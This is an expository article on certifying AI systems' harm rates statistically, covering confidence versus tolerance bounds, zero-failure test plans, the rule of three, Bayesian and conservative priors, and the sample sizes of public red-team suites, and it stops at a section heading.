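# Confidence bounds and tolerance bounds in certifying the harm rate of AI systems

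## What a statistical safety certificate claims

A statistical safety certificate states that harm from a system stays within some limit, based on a random sample of the system's behaviour. An auditor, a regulator or the developer runs the system many times, counts the harmful outcomes, and infers from the count how often harm will occur in unobserved use. AI systems need this kind of evidence because nobody can work out their failure rate from their design. *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms, 2023), a position paper with a co-author from the certification company TÜV Austria, argues that no analysis can predict what training a large neural network will produce, so any claim about how the network performs in the world has to be statistical.

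Such a claim can take two forms, and it's easy to mistake one for the other.

### One clean test, two certificates

Suppose a developer offers one language model to 4,000 business customers and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that all of them send it the same amount of traffic. A regulator accepts at most one harmful response in 1,000. An auditor draws 3,000 responses at random from the whole traffic, and a reviewer reads every one. None is harmful. The auditor could now sign either of these statements:

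- With 95% confidence, the model's harm rate is below 1 in 1,000.
- With 95% confidence, at least 95% of deployments have a harm rate below 1 in 50.

The harm rate is the probability that one trial, drawn from a stated population of use, produces an output or action that counts as harmful. A deployment is one customer's or product's use of the model, with its own mix of requests and therefore its own harm rate. The first certificate bounds the average harm rate over all traffic at 1 in 1,000. The second covers the separate harm rates of the 4,000 deployments, and bounds at least 95% of them below 1 in 50. Here the second follows from the first, because if more than 5% of the deployments had a harm rate of 1 in 50 or worse, they alone would push the average above 1 in 1,000. An auditor who wants a stricter figure than 1 in 50 generally has to sample customer by customer.

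The two can differ widely. Suppose 400 of the customers use the model in settings where 1 response in 200 is harmful, and the other 3,600 never get a harmful response. The average is then 1 in 2,000, half of what the regulator accepts, so the first certificate is true. But one customer in ten has a harm rate five times the regulator's limit, so an auditor who certified that 95% of deployments are below 1 in 1,000 would be wrong.

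Deployments of one model can differ in this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site than through the bare programming interface (API). The site adds safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before every conversation. Anthropic described a similar effect for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared several companies' models through the API and through their consumer interfaces, with 30 runs in each setting. For Claude, the 95% interval for the rate of one behaviour was 0 to 11% through the API and 56 to 86% in one consumer-interface setting. All the runs used a single scenario, so the size of that gap can't be generalised to other scenarios, but it does show that a harm rate measured in one product may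 not hold in another.

The second certificate uses the figure 95% in two unrelated senses. "At least 95% of deployments" is the share of the population that the auditor promises to cover. "With 95% confidence" describes the reliability of the method. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) defines this probability over datasets. If the auditor repeated the procedure many times with fresh samples, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a true statement. An auditor could instead promise to cover 99% of deployments with 90% confidence. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems*, which calls these two figures "probability content" and "confidence level", advises setting both as high as possible where safety is at stake.

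The first certificate is supported by an upper confidence bound, a number computed from the sample that is at or above the true harm rate in at least a stated fraction of repeated samples. The second is supported by a tolerance bound, a limit that, with stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population does not exceed. As responses accumulate, the confidence bound approaches the true average. The tolerance bound approaches a point in the spread of the deployments, and more data doesn't remove that spread because it comes from real differences between customers. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same distinction for repeated training runs of a learning algorithm. Confidence intervals shrink to zero as the runs accumulate, but tolerance intervals don't, because they reflect the variation between runs.

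### Why zero observed harm is not a harm rate of zero

The auditor saw no harmful responses in 3,000, but certifies only that the harm rate is "below 1 in 1,000". The same problem arises in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* in response to a boom in endoscopic surgery, when surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their own series of operations. They reminded readers that an event absent from one series can still happen in the next. *Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that moves low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds without monitoring. The absence of harm among the first 100 patients suggests that the risk is low, but can't establish that it is zero.

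This is because a small sample usually contains no instances of a rare event, whatever its exact rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would pass a test with no harmful output. AdvBench, a widely used public test set, has 520 adversarial prompts. A model exactly at the regulator's limit of one harmful output in 1,000 trials would have a 59.4% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is more likely than not. The table below gives Kaur's figures and adds a row, calculated the same way, for the 3,000 responses in the running example.

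| Trials, none harmful | True rate 1 in 100 | True rate 1 in 1,000 | True rate 1 in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 74.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.8% |

*Probability that a model with the stated harm rate shows no harm at all, if the trials are independent.*

The same 520 clean prompts are strong evidence against a harm rate of 1 in 100 but almost no evidence against 1 in 10,000. In the running example, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced a clean test just under 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out that rate with 95% confidence but can't rule out 1 in 2,000.

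The textbook "plus or minus" formula, based on the normal approximation, is unsuitable when a test finds no harm. *Not the Same Protector* notes that it gives intervals of zero or negative width for proportions at or near 0 or 1, so an auditor who used it after such a test would report a harm rate of zero with no uncertainty. Under the Wilson interval, which behaves better in these cases, zero harmful outcomes in 30 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 11%.

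A clean test doesn't show whether harm is possible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when harm is rare, the lower bound computed from samples is often zero. For example, 3,000 clean responses are consistent with a true harm rate of 1 in 2,000, 1 in a million or zero.

### What the auditor has to specify

"Below 1 in 1,000" means nothing until the auditor has said one in 1,000 of what, in whose judgment, and in what use. For the running example a full specification might look like this:

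| Part of the claim | Running example |
| --- | --- |
| Harmful event | A response that gives usable help with a serious crime or encourages self-harm |
| Judge | A trained reviewer with a written rubric |
| Trial unit | One response |
| Operating distribution | All requests from the 4,000 customers, each customer counting equally |
| Norm | 1 harmful response in 1,000 |
| Confidence level | 95% |

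A test counts the events that the judge identifies, so the event and the judge should be specified together. Kaur observes that a stricter judge, one who flags borderline answers, raises the measured harm rate even when the model hasn't changed. Missing harmful responses is a more dangerous error for a certificate. If the judge misses half of them, a model with a true harm rate of 2 in 1,000 will appear to have a rate of 1 in 1,000.

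The trial unit is what counts as one trial: a response, a conversation, a task or a whole testing campaign. The choice of unit can greatly change the harm rate. If harms occur independently, a model that produces 1 harmful response in 1,000 will produce at least one in about 2% of twenty-response conversations. Real usage figures show a similar dependence on the unit. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025), OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. These are rates of what users write, not of harm by the model, and the two definitions differ slightly.

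Published safety results don't always let a reader convert a harm rate per prompt into a rate per response. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that scored as more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among them. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the rate per response could be anywhere from a fifth of the rate per prompt to all of it. A customer would want to know the rate per response, because users receive individual responses.

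Overcounting trials is a larger error in adaptive testing, where an expert attacker adjusts each attempt based on the last. Kaur counts a hundred such attempts as one trial because they depend on each other, so an auditor who counted them separately would claim a hundred times as much evidence as the test provided. A second trial requires a different operator or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

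The operating distribution is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. Nessler and colleagues give the example of a knife, whose maker might ask how likely it is to fail at cutting a vegetable during the preparation of a meal in a private European household. The answer would probably differ in a commercial kitchen or in a household in China. They want the maker of an AI system to describe the distribution as a procedure, clearly enough that an independent engineer could follow it and collect one random sample at a time.

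A published figure shows why these parts matter. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points, so about 12 responses in 1,000 were not harmless. This figure can't settle whether the model breaches a norm of 1 in 1,000, because the test requests differed from most customers' traffic. The testers sent requests that violated Anthropic's usage policy, in English only, and scored a single response to each. Most customers' traffic contains few such requests, but it may contain long conversations and other languages, which the test left out.

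### Setting the norm and testing against it

The norm is the only one of the six parts that no test can supply. How much harm is acceptable depends on what the harm is, who bears it and what the system is good for. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, have a public authority make this choice before any testing starts, and Nessler and colleagues want the minimum requirements to be based on a risk analysis of the particular application. The order matters because a developer who could pick the norm after seeing the results would choose a figure that the data supported, and every test would end in a certificate.

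The norm does not determine how sure the auditor must be that the system meets it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways for a developer to compare a measured risk with a threshold. The developer can check whether the mean estimate is below the threshold, or whether the upper end of the confidence interval is. Under the first rule, ten clean responses would be enough in the running example, because the observed rate of zero is below 1 in 1,000. Under the second rule, the same norm requires about 3,000. By Kaur's figures, going from 95% to 99% confidence lengthens a clean test from about 3,000 trials to about 4,600, while making the norm ten times as strict at 95% confidence lengthens it to about 30,000.

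A test can make two kinds of error. A false approval occurs when the test certifies a system that doesn't meet the requirement, and α usually denotes the highest probability of this error that a rule allows. A confidence level of 95% corresponds to an α of 5%. Levy and Perl stress that the probability of a false approval never reaches zero and that the law has to accommodate it. A false refusal occurs when the test rejects a system that does meet the requirement, and the confidence level doesn't limit how often this happens. If the auditor in the running example certifies only when all 3,000 responses are clean, a model with a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the norm, still fails about 26% of the time. A model at 1 in 2,000, which also meets the requirement, fails about 78% of the time.

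So choosing how certain to be is also partly a value judgment. Whoever sets α decides how to weigh the public's exposure to an unsafe system against the loss from withholding a safe one. Kaur makes this explicit by deriving the required strength of evidence from how much worse one error is than the other and how likely the system seemed to be unsafe before testing. For example, a regulator might consider an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and initially think the model's harm rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Under Kaur's rule, this regulator needs about 9,200 clean trials before approving the model, three times as many as the auditor ran.

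## Confidence bounds as a test of a stated norm

The 3,000 trials in the running example come from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count of harmful responses when trials are independent and share one harm rate. If the true harm rate is $p$, the probability of at most $x$ harmful responses in $n$ trials is

$$F(x; n, p) = \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

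For a fixed $x$ this probability falls as $p$ rises, because a more harmful model is less likely to produce so few harms. The exact upper confidence bound, $U$, is the harm rate at which a count as low as the observed one would have probability exactly α:

$$F(x; n, U) = \alpha.$$

Any rate above $U$ would give the observed result a probability below α, so the auditor rules it out. This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound. *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) described limits that are correct in a specified percentage of repeated samples and supplied charts for planning the sample size. Software now computes $U$ as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $x+1$ and $n-x$, except that $U$ is 1 if every trial is harmful. *RubricWorld* (2026), which applies these bounds to changes in an automated grader's rubric, points out that the beta quantile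 is only a way of computing the bound here, although Bayesian statisticians often use beta distributions to describe prior beliefs.

The number of clean trials required depends on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* uses the two-sided interval, which splits α equally between a lower and an upper limit. Only the upper limit matters for certification. After 3,000 clean responses, the one-sided 95% bound is 0.0998%, just inside the norm of 0.1%, while the two-sided 95% interval extends to 0.123%. A regulator who asked for the two-sided interval would require 3,688 clean trials instead of 2,995, perhaps without meaning to.

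### Why the bound and the test give the same decision

Instead of computing a bound, an auditor could test the hypothesis that the harm rate exceeds the norm $p_0$. The auditor rejects this hypothesis if a model exactly at the norm would produce the observed number of harms or fewer with probability at most α. The model therefore passes when $F(x; n, p_0) \le \alpha$.

This is the same rule as "certify if $U \le p_0$". By definition $F(x; n, U) = \alpha$, and $F$ falls as the harm rate rises, so $F(x; n, p_0) \le \alpha$ exactly when $U \le p_0$. In the running example, a model at the norm would give 3,000 clean responses 4.97% of the time, so the auditor certifies under either rule. If one of the 3,000 responses is harmful, the bound rises to 0.158%. A model at the norm would give at most one harmful response 19.9% of the time, so the auditor refuses under either rule.

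Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, use this equivalence to predict the outcome of a certification. If $c$ is the largest number of failures that still passes, a model with true harm rate $p$ passes with probability $F(c; n, p)$. At any rate above the norm, this is less than $F(c; n, p_0)$, which is at most α, so the probability of false approval is below α. At rates below the norm, the false refusal rate is $1 - F(c; n, p)$. Priye and colleagues checked the predictions against simulations in 432 settings and found a mean absolute difference of 0.00067.

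The bound is "exact" in the sense that its error rate never exceeds α, though it can be well below α. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulatory authorities require exact intervals for this reason, but that the guarantee has drawbacks. One arises because the number of harms must be a whole number. Suppose the auditor runs 4,000 trials instead of 2,995. Allowing one failure would let a model at the norm pass 9.1% of the time, which exceeds α, so the auditor must still allow none. With the extra trials, the false approval rate at the norm drops to 1.8%, which is lower than required, and the chance of passing for a model at half the norm drops from 22% to 14%.

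### Zero-failure plans and the rule of three

A zero-failure plan certifies only if no harm occurs in a fixed number of trials. A model at the norm gets through $n$ trials without harm with probability $(1-p_0)^n$. Setting this to at most α and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1 - p_0)}.$$

At 95% confidence a norm of 1% requires 298.1 trials, which rounds up to 299. A norm of 0.1% requires 2,995.

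The required number of clean trials is roughly 3 divided by the norm, because $\ln(0.05)$ is very close to −3 and $\ln(1-p_0)$ is close to $-p_0$ when the norm is small. The same approximation gives the rule of three, which puts the upper 95% limit on the harm rate at about $3/n$ after $n$ clean trials. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, it gives 10%, which is slightly more cautious than the exact bound of 9.5%.

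The rule also shows how much testing very strict norms require. Levy and Perl cite the aviation requirement that a function such as flight control fail with probability no more than one in a billion per working hour. Testing that directly would take about three billion hours without a failure. The only ways around this are to weaken the claim or to know something about the system besides its test results. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) takes the second approach for ordinary software. Its method uses a logic solver to prove how a program behaves on whole regions of its inputs, and samples only the regions that the solver can't settle. In one example, a single call to the solver settles 99.43% of the expected inputs of a small safety monitor, and each run in the remaining region then counts as much as 176 ordinary runs. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated,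 the method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling. But the tool works on deterministic programs with integer arithmetic. Levy and Perl report that formal verification of neural networks becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, so for now it can do little to reduce the number of runs that the three-over-$n$ rule requires for a large language model.

A plan can also allow failures. If it allows one, the auditor needs the smallest $n$ for which $F(1; n, p_0)$ is at most 5%. For a norm of 1% this is 473 trials (at 472 the probability is still 5.02%), and for a norm of 0.1% it is 4,742. Allowing one failure therefore makes the test about 58% longer than allowing none.

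### False refusal, and how to reduce it

In the running example's zero-failure test, a model whose harm rate is half the norm fails about 78% of the time, and one at a tenth of the norm fails about 26% of the time, because a single harmful response is enough to fail.

A plan with a larger sample and a few permitted failures separates good models from bad ones much better. The table shows four plans for a norm of 0.1%. Each uses the smallest sample that keeps the chance of false approval at or below 5% for its number of permitted failures.

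| Failures allowed | Trials | Passes at the norm | Passes at half the norm | Passes at a tenth of the norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 5% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 5% | 82% | over 99.9% |

Under the last plan, a model at the norm produces 19 or 20 harmful responses on average in 19,439 trials and has a 5% chance of producing 12 or fewer, the most the plan allows. A model at half the norm produces about 10 on average and stays within the limit in 82% of tests. The plan gives the public the same protection at the norm as the zero-failure plan, and it lowers a good developer's chance of refusal from 78% to 18%. It requires six and a half times as many trials, and somebody has to judge each one.

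The regulator's norm allows some harm, so the auditor can certify a model that did harm 12 times in testing. Twelve harms in 19,439 trials are better evidence of compliance than 5 in 8,000 would be. But the auditor can't choose the number of permitted failures after seeing the results, or let the developer retest until the model passes, because the 5% figure holds only for a single test with the number of trials and permitted failures fixed beforehand.

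As a model's true harm rate approaches the norm, its chance of passing falls towards α, whatever the sample size. By the usual normal approximation, a model at 90% of the 0.1% norm would need roughly 600,000 trials for an 80% chance of passing. Priye and colleagues give a similar result for systems that answer only when they appear reliable enough. With an accepted error rate of 10% and a true rate of 5%, a single group of cases needs 179 examples for an 80% chance of certification. If the developer wants fifty groups certified at once, with a 5% chance of any false certificate among them, each group needs 450 examples. If the true error rate is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. The developer's margin below the norm therefore matters far more than the number of groups. A developer facing such a test has to aim well below the norm, and a regulator who wants to know what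 standard the test imposes in practice should look at the harm rate at which models usually pass.

### What existing red-team suites can certify

Kaur compared eight public safety test suites with the sample sizes that certification needs. Seven have more than the 299 prompts required at a norm of 1%, but none has the 2,995 required at 0.1%, and the largest has only 2,100. The table covers five of the suites, with gaps in Kaur's figures filled using the same formulas.

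| Suite | Prompts | Chance that a model at 0.1% produces no harm | 95% upper bound after a clean run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XSTest | 250 | 77.9% | 1 in 84 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 73.1% | 1 in 105 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 67.0% | 1 in 134 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 59.4% | 1 in 174 |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 12.2% | 1 in 701 |

The middle column is the false approval rate of a rule that certifies "at most 1 in 1,000" after any clean run. The last column gives the claim that a clean run supports, which a developer could publish without further testing. The table compares the suites only by size. XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so neither measures the harm rate of the running example. The figures are also calculated as if prompts were independent, though many suites contain families of prompts built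 from one template.

Kaur also asks at what point larger suites stop being a realistic answer. The calculation compares two possibilities: the model has an elevated harm rate $p$, or it has a lower rate $rp$. After $n$ clean trials, the odds in favour of the elevated rate shrink by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

Suppose the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, and an auditor calls a clean result informative only if it at least halves the odds that the rate is elevated. The test then needs about $1.39/p$ trials, where $p$ is the elevated rate. If anyone can run at most 100,000 independent trials, no clean result is informative for harm rates below about 1 in 72,000. The confidence bound has a similar limit, because 100,000 clean trials support a bound of about 1 in 33,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other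 evidence.

The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and its harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates, not measurements Kaur made on the suites. This weakens any claim about where a particular model or harm category sits relative to the boundary. The sample sizes are unaffected because they follow from the binomial formula, and Kaur describes them as elementary mathematics. The boundary also depends on the chosen ceiling of 100,000 trials. A developer with automated prompts and an automated judge might run a million, which would lower the boundary tenfold, although at such low rates the judge's mistakes could easily outnumber the harms.

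Kaur suggests instead using a red-team campaign that distinguishes well between unsafe and acceptable models. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts aimed at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. These percentages are illustrative, and a laboratory would need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability in order to estimate the first. A failed campaign is evidence that a model is acceptable, but it doesn't estimate how often harm will occur in use, so it can't by itself show compliance with a norm of 1 in 1,000.

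### The probability that this model meets the norm

When certification requires a 95% upper confidence bound below 1 in 1,000, a model that breaches this norm would pass at most 5% of the time. A regulator who reads "with 95% confidence, the harm rate is below 1 in 1,000" will probably take it to mean that the model has a 95% chance of meeting the norm. But the share of passing models that breach the norm also depends on how many such models developers submit.

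Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 800 with a harm rate of 1.1 in 1,000 and 200 with a rate of 0.5 in 1,000. The auditor gives each the 2,995-trial test. About 30 of the 800 bad models pass (3.7%), and about 45 of the 200 good ones (22%). So 40% of the certified models breach the norm, even though the test worked as designed. The regulator therefore can't use the confidence level alone to work out the probability that a certified model meets the norm. The bad models in this example are only slightly over the limit; at 5 in 1,000, almost none would have passed.

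Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it requires a prior distribution, which states how likely each harm rate is before the test. A simple choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this prior, $n$ clean trials give a probability of $1-(1-p_0)^{n+1}$ that the model meets the norm. This probability reaches 95% after 2,994 trials, one fewer than the confidence bound requires. The close match does not justify reading the bound as a Bayesian probability, because the uniform prior gives the model only a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting the norm before any testing. Few regulators would hold that belief about a model that its developer had trained to be safe.

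*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that different "noninformative" priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when a test finds no events, and that cautious 95% bounds may backfire when used in later predictions or decisions. For example, a regulator who ranked two models by their upper bounds might prefer the one with the longer test to the one with less harm. The paper recommends putting all the available information into the prior, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

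Relying on a complete prior distribution is risky for a safety certificate. With few or no failures in the data, the result depends largely on the prior, and a developer who has to specify a complete distribution will include assumptions that no evidence supports. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose a compromise for autonomous vehicles called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The method then reports the lowest probability of meeting the requirement that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives the system.

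In their version the assessor supplies three numbers:

- an engineering goal ε, stricter than the norm
- the confidence θ, before testing, that the system meets that goal
- a lower limit on the failure rate, meaning the best that current technology could achieve

If the test is clean, the worst prior has a simple form. It puts probability θ exactly at ε, the least safe rate that still meets the goal, and the remaining 1 − θ just above the norm, where a bad system is hardest to detect. The odds that the system meets the norm are then

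$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p_0}\right)^n.$$

Suppose the goal in the running example is a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the norm. The odds have to reach 19 to 1 for a 95% probability.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Clean trials needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |

The confidence bound's 2,995 trials correspond to a prior confidence of about 56%. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. Their method requires 69 million if the assessor is 90% confident that the design is a hundred times safer than a human, and 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident.

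The conservative method can therefore require less testing than the classical one, depending on θ. With θ at 95%, the number of trials in the running example falls to zero, and the regulator would be certifying the model on the developer's reputation. The method provides some protection against this. If these are the only prior beliefs, no amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε, and a failure greatly increases the testing required. After one harmful response, the worst prior moves the "safe" probability from ε to the lower limit, where a failure is almost impossible, so the failure counts heavily against the system being safe. With θ at 90% and a lower limit of 1 in a million, one failure raises the number of trials from 830 to about 7,700, compared with 4,742 for the confidence bound. In the paper's example with one fatality, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles,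 compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, apply the approach to a different question, whether software will handle a given number of future demands without failing. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% probability that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, and use the worst prior consistent with them. For this target and two similar ones, the requirement rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands. Under some sets of beliefs, no amount of further testing is enough after a single failure, because the worst prior can give even the "reliable" software a failure rate that misses the target. They think this result correctly reflects how little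 the assessor knew. The worst prior also depends on the measure of safety, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an assessor who uses the worst prior for one measure to calculate another will get a result that is too optimistic.

For AI systems, the difficulty is justifying a value of θ. Zhao and colleagues look to the record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and to simple safety mechanisms, such as a module that stops a car, which needn't use machine learning and so can be verified by conventional methods. A language model's developer has weaker evidence of both kinds, because its filters are often learned models too, and the record of earlier models is evidence only so far as the new one resembles them. The developer also gains from a high θ, so an authority that used the method would have to set the figure itself or give the task to someone independent. The confidence bound doesn't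 require θ, so a regulator who can't defend a value for it can still use the bound to limit how often a bad model passes.

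## Tolerance bounds and the share they cover

A confidence bound on the average harm rate tells a customer little about how far above average their own deployment might be. A tolerance bound addresses the individual deployments. Suppose the auditor in the running example draws customers at random and, to keep things simple, can measure each one's harm rate exactly. From these values the auditor computes a limit $U$. Let $F(u)$ be the share of all deployments with a harm rate at or below $u$. Then $U$ is an upper tolerance bound with content $c$ and confidence $1-\alpha$ if

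$$\Pr\big(F(U) \ge c\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The probability refers to the draw of customers. A different sample would give a different $U$, so the share that $U$ actually covers varies too. *Normal Tolerance Interval Procedures in the tolerance Package* (Young, 2016) gives the same definition for continuous distributions, with an equals sign in place of the outer "at least".

In the running example, a content of 95% allows up to 200 of the 4,000 customers to have harm rates above $U$. A confidence of 95% means that in at most 5% of repetitions the auditor draws customers with such low harm rates that more than 200 of the 4,000 have rates above $U$. Neither percentage limits how high those 200 harm rates can be, so the certificate would still be true if each of them were 1 in 2.

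### Wilks's formula

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a way to set such a limit without assuming anything about the distribution's shape. The auditor uses the largest value in the sample.

Let $Q$ be the lowest harm rate that at least a share $c$ of deployments do not exceed. The largest of $n$ sampled values covers too few deployments only if all $n$ values fall below $Q$. Each does so with probability at most $c$, so all of them do with probability at most $c^n$. The largest value therefore covers at least a share $c$ with confidence

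$$1 - c^n.$$

Setting this to at least $1-\alpha$ gives $n \ge \ln\alpha / \ln c$. The National Academies' *Testing of Body Armor Materials* (2012) gives the same formula for the smallest sample that allows the largest observation to be used as the limit. For 95% content with 95% confidence, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 customers. For 99% content with the same confidence, it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. The zero-failure plan for a norm of 1% has the same length, because both calculations use the probability that a sample misses a rare group entirely.

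In an earlier version of the running example, 400 customers had a harm rate of 1 in 200 and the other 3,600 had a rate of zero. A sample of 59 would include at least one of the 400 about 99.8% of the time. The auditor would then report a limit of 1 in 200 and rightly decline to certify that 95% of deployments are below 1 in 1,000.

One sample supports many pairs of percentages. The largest of 59 values justifies all of these claims:

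| Share covered | Confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 95.2% |
| 98% | 69.6% |
| 99% | 44.7% |

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the Statistical Aspects of the Safety Analysis*, consider this lack of uniqueness a serious objection to the method. It does little harm if the regulator fixes the share and confidence level in advance. But a developer who could choose them might advertise "99.8% confidence" after the same test, and a hurried reader would mistake that for a stronger result.

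The auditor can also use the second-largest value, so that a single freak customer doesn't set the limit. This value falls below $Q$ if at most one sampled customer is at or above $Q$. For a continuous distribution, the general formula in *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* then gives a confidence of

$$1 - c^n - n(1-c)c^{n-1}.$$

The second-largest value gives 95% content with 95% confidence when $n$ is 93. With larger samples, the auditor can use a value further down the ranking. In a sample of 1,000 customers, the 39th-largest value is enough for the same guarantee. Average coverage also moves closer to the required 95%. The largest of 59 values covers 98.3% of deployments on average, while the 39th-largest of 1,000 covers 96.1%.

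### Assuming a normal distribution

Wilks's formula is expensive when each value takes a long test to obtain. With 10 customers, the largest value covers 95% of deployments with only 40% confidence. If the auditor is willing to assume that the values follow a normal distribution, 10 can be enough. The limit is then the sample mean plus $k$ sample standard deviations, with

$$k = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\; t_{n-1;\,1-\alpha}\!\left(\sqrt{n}\, z_c\right).$$

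Here $z_c$ is the point below which a share $c$ of a standard normal distribution lies, and $t$ is a quantile of the noncentral t-distribution, which allows for errors in both the sample mean and the sample standard deviation. If the auditor knew the true mean and standard deviation, $k$ for 95% content would be 1.645. At 95% confidence, Young's software gives a $k$ of 2.396 for 20 values and 2.911 for 10.

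Young's example is a machine that fills one-litre milk containers. A sample of 20 has a mean of 1.004 litres, and the upper limit for 90% of containers, with 95% confidence, is 1.046 litres. This limit assumes that the volumes are normally distributed. A normality test gives no evidence against that assumption, but a sample of 20 provides little information about the far tail, where the limit lies.

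The assumption is much less plausible for harm rates, because most deployments may have rates close to zero while a few have far higher ones. Suppose the auditor applies the formula to 20 customers from the population in which 400 of the 4,000 have a harm rate of 1 in 200. To cover 95% of deployments, the limit has to reach 1 in 200, which happens only if the sample includes at least three of the 400. Only 32% of samples do, so a certificate that claims 95% confidence is false in about two-thirds of samples.

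More data makes this worse, because $k$ falls towards 1.645 as the sample grows and the limit settles at about 1 in 337. With a large enough sample, the auditor would almost always certify that 95% of deployments have harm rates below 1 in 337, even though a tenth of them have a rate of 1 in 200.

Smoother distributions with long tails cause the same error. Pál and Makai imitate the output of a safety calculation with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. With a large sample, the normal formula for 99% content gives a limit that covers only 96.9% of that distribution, so about three times as many values exceed the limit as the certificate allows. Young's software can take logarithms first, which fixes the problem if the data are lognormal. An auditor of harm rates often can't do this because the data include zeros, which have no logarithm.

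### A guarantee for the next case only

A prediction bound is a limit meant to hold for the next value with a stated probability. It requires much less data than a tolerance bound. If the auditor samples 19 customers and then draws a twentieth, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest harm rate, ignoring ties. The twentieth customer's rate has a 1 in 20 chance of being the highest, so 19 customers are enough for a 95% prediction bound, which is the highest rate among them.

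The largest of 19 values covers 95% of deployments on average across samples. By Wilks's formula, however, it covers at least 95% in only 62% of samples, and in 13.5% it covers less than 90%.

Proschan, in *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 National Bureau of Standards report, shows that an interval that captures one future observation with a given probability is identical to an interval that contains that share of the population on average. He warns that the probability applies to repeatedly drawing a first sample and then a new one, not to drawing one first sample followed by many new ones. A safety certificate is the second case, because the auditor tests once and every later customer relies on the result. If the test happened to draw a sample with unusually little harm, the limit is too low for all those customers.

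Proschan's example of an average-coverage interval uses 30 batteries with a mean of 7.52 volts and a standard deviation of 0.90. The interval extends 2.079 standard deviations on either side of the mean, from 5.65 to 9.39 volts. An interval that contains 95% of the batteries with 95% confidence would have to extend about 2.55 standard deviations on either side, from about 5.2 to 9.8 volts.

### Conformal prediction and bounds on a model's loss

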